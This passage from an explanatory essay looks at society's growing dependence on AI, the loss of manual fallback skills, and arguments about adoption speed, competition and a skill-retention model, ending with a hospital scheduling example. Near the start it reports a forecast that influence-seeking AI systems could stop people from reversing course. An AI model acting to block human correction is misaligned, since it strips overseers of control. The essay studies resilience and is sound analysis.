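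Part of his forecast concerns AI systems that have come to seek influence, so it goes beyond the argument about systems without lasting goals. In a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, he said people might be unable to reverse course after handing over most work to AI, both because they would have no other options and because the AI systems could stop them. The lack of options would be a problem even if the systems were entirely passive.

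These are arguments about where incentives lead, not measurements. *Why do we need social singularity* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled, or if AI stayed unreliable at some tasks, employers would have to keep people for the tasks AI couldn't do reliably. The earlier cases support a narrower version of the forecast. Colonial lost experienced manual operators and Norsk Hydro removed manual controls, though neither case involved AI.

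### Reasons to expect less dependence

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, and most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. They cite a survey in which 40% of US adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. They argue that businesses have their own reason to keep control, because a poorly controlled system makes too many expensive mistakes. They recommend automatic limits, like the circuit breakers that pause trading on stock exchanges, and designs that let people reverse what an AI system has done.

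The survey is now more than two years old, and some companies have moved much faster, including Anthropic, where Claude now writes most of the code. This does not refute a prediction about dangerous work, since programmers can usually test code before they use it. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* objects to the reasoning itself, arguing that even if AI's effects arrive gradually at first, they will not necessarily continue to resemble those of earlier technologies.

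Slow adoption gives organisations time to prepare, but manual skills can disappear just as slowly, so fallback capacity depends on whether organisations use that time. Narayanan and Kapoor call for policies to make society more resilient, but in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) they acknowledge that governments have so far been reluctant to invest in resilience.

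Competition could also reward organisations that can cope without AI. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) expects accidents involving AI to become a normal part of business, and argues that a firm should therefore maximise its gains from AI minus the cost of accidents. A firm that gains £100 million a year from AI and loses £30 million to failures would end up £10 million behind a more cautious rival that gains £90 million and loses £10 million.

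Jackson's argument works best when failures are frequent and the firm pays for them itself. A company that has several failures a year will soon learn the value of a fallback, but the payments company in the earlier example had little to gain from preparing. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) describes the result as "capability debt", because the savings appear immediately while the loss of ability appears only later.

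### Keeping enough people to stop the system

*The enrichment paradox* (2026) uses a mathematical model to estimate how much practice people need to keep their skills. In the model, the most reliable AI leaves people most vulnerable in the long run because they practise least. A society that relied on AI for ten years would need centuries of practice to recover its skills. When AI is highly capable, doing 20% of tasks without it would preserve 92% more ability than using AI for all of them.

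These results come from the model's assumptions, not from observations. The 92% is also a relative increase, so people who would otherwise keep a tenth of their ability would keep about a fifth. A recovery time of centuries is hard to believe for ordinary work, at least while some experienced people are still alive.

The hospital could follow the 20% rule by scheduling 200 shifts a day by hand. At the earlier error rates, this would cause only about one extra bad shift a day. But if two or three full-time schedulers did all of this work, the hospital would still have too few people to stop the AI completely. It would do better to have 12 people take turns, each scheduling one day in five and doing other work the rest of the time. This would take about the same number of working hours, and if the AI developed a fault, all 12 could work together to schedule every shift by hand for as long as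 their other work could wait.
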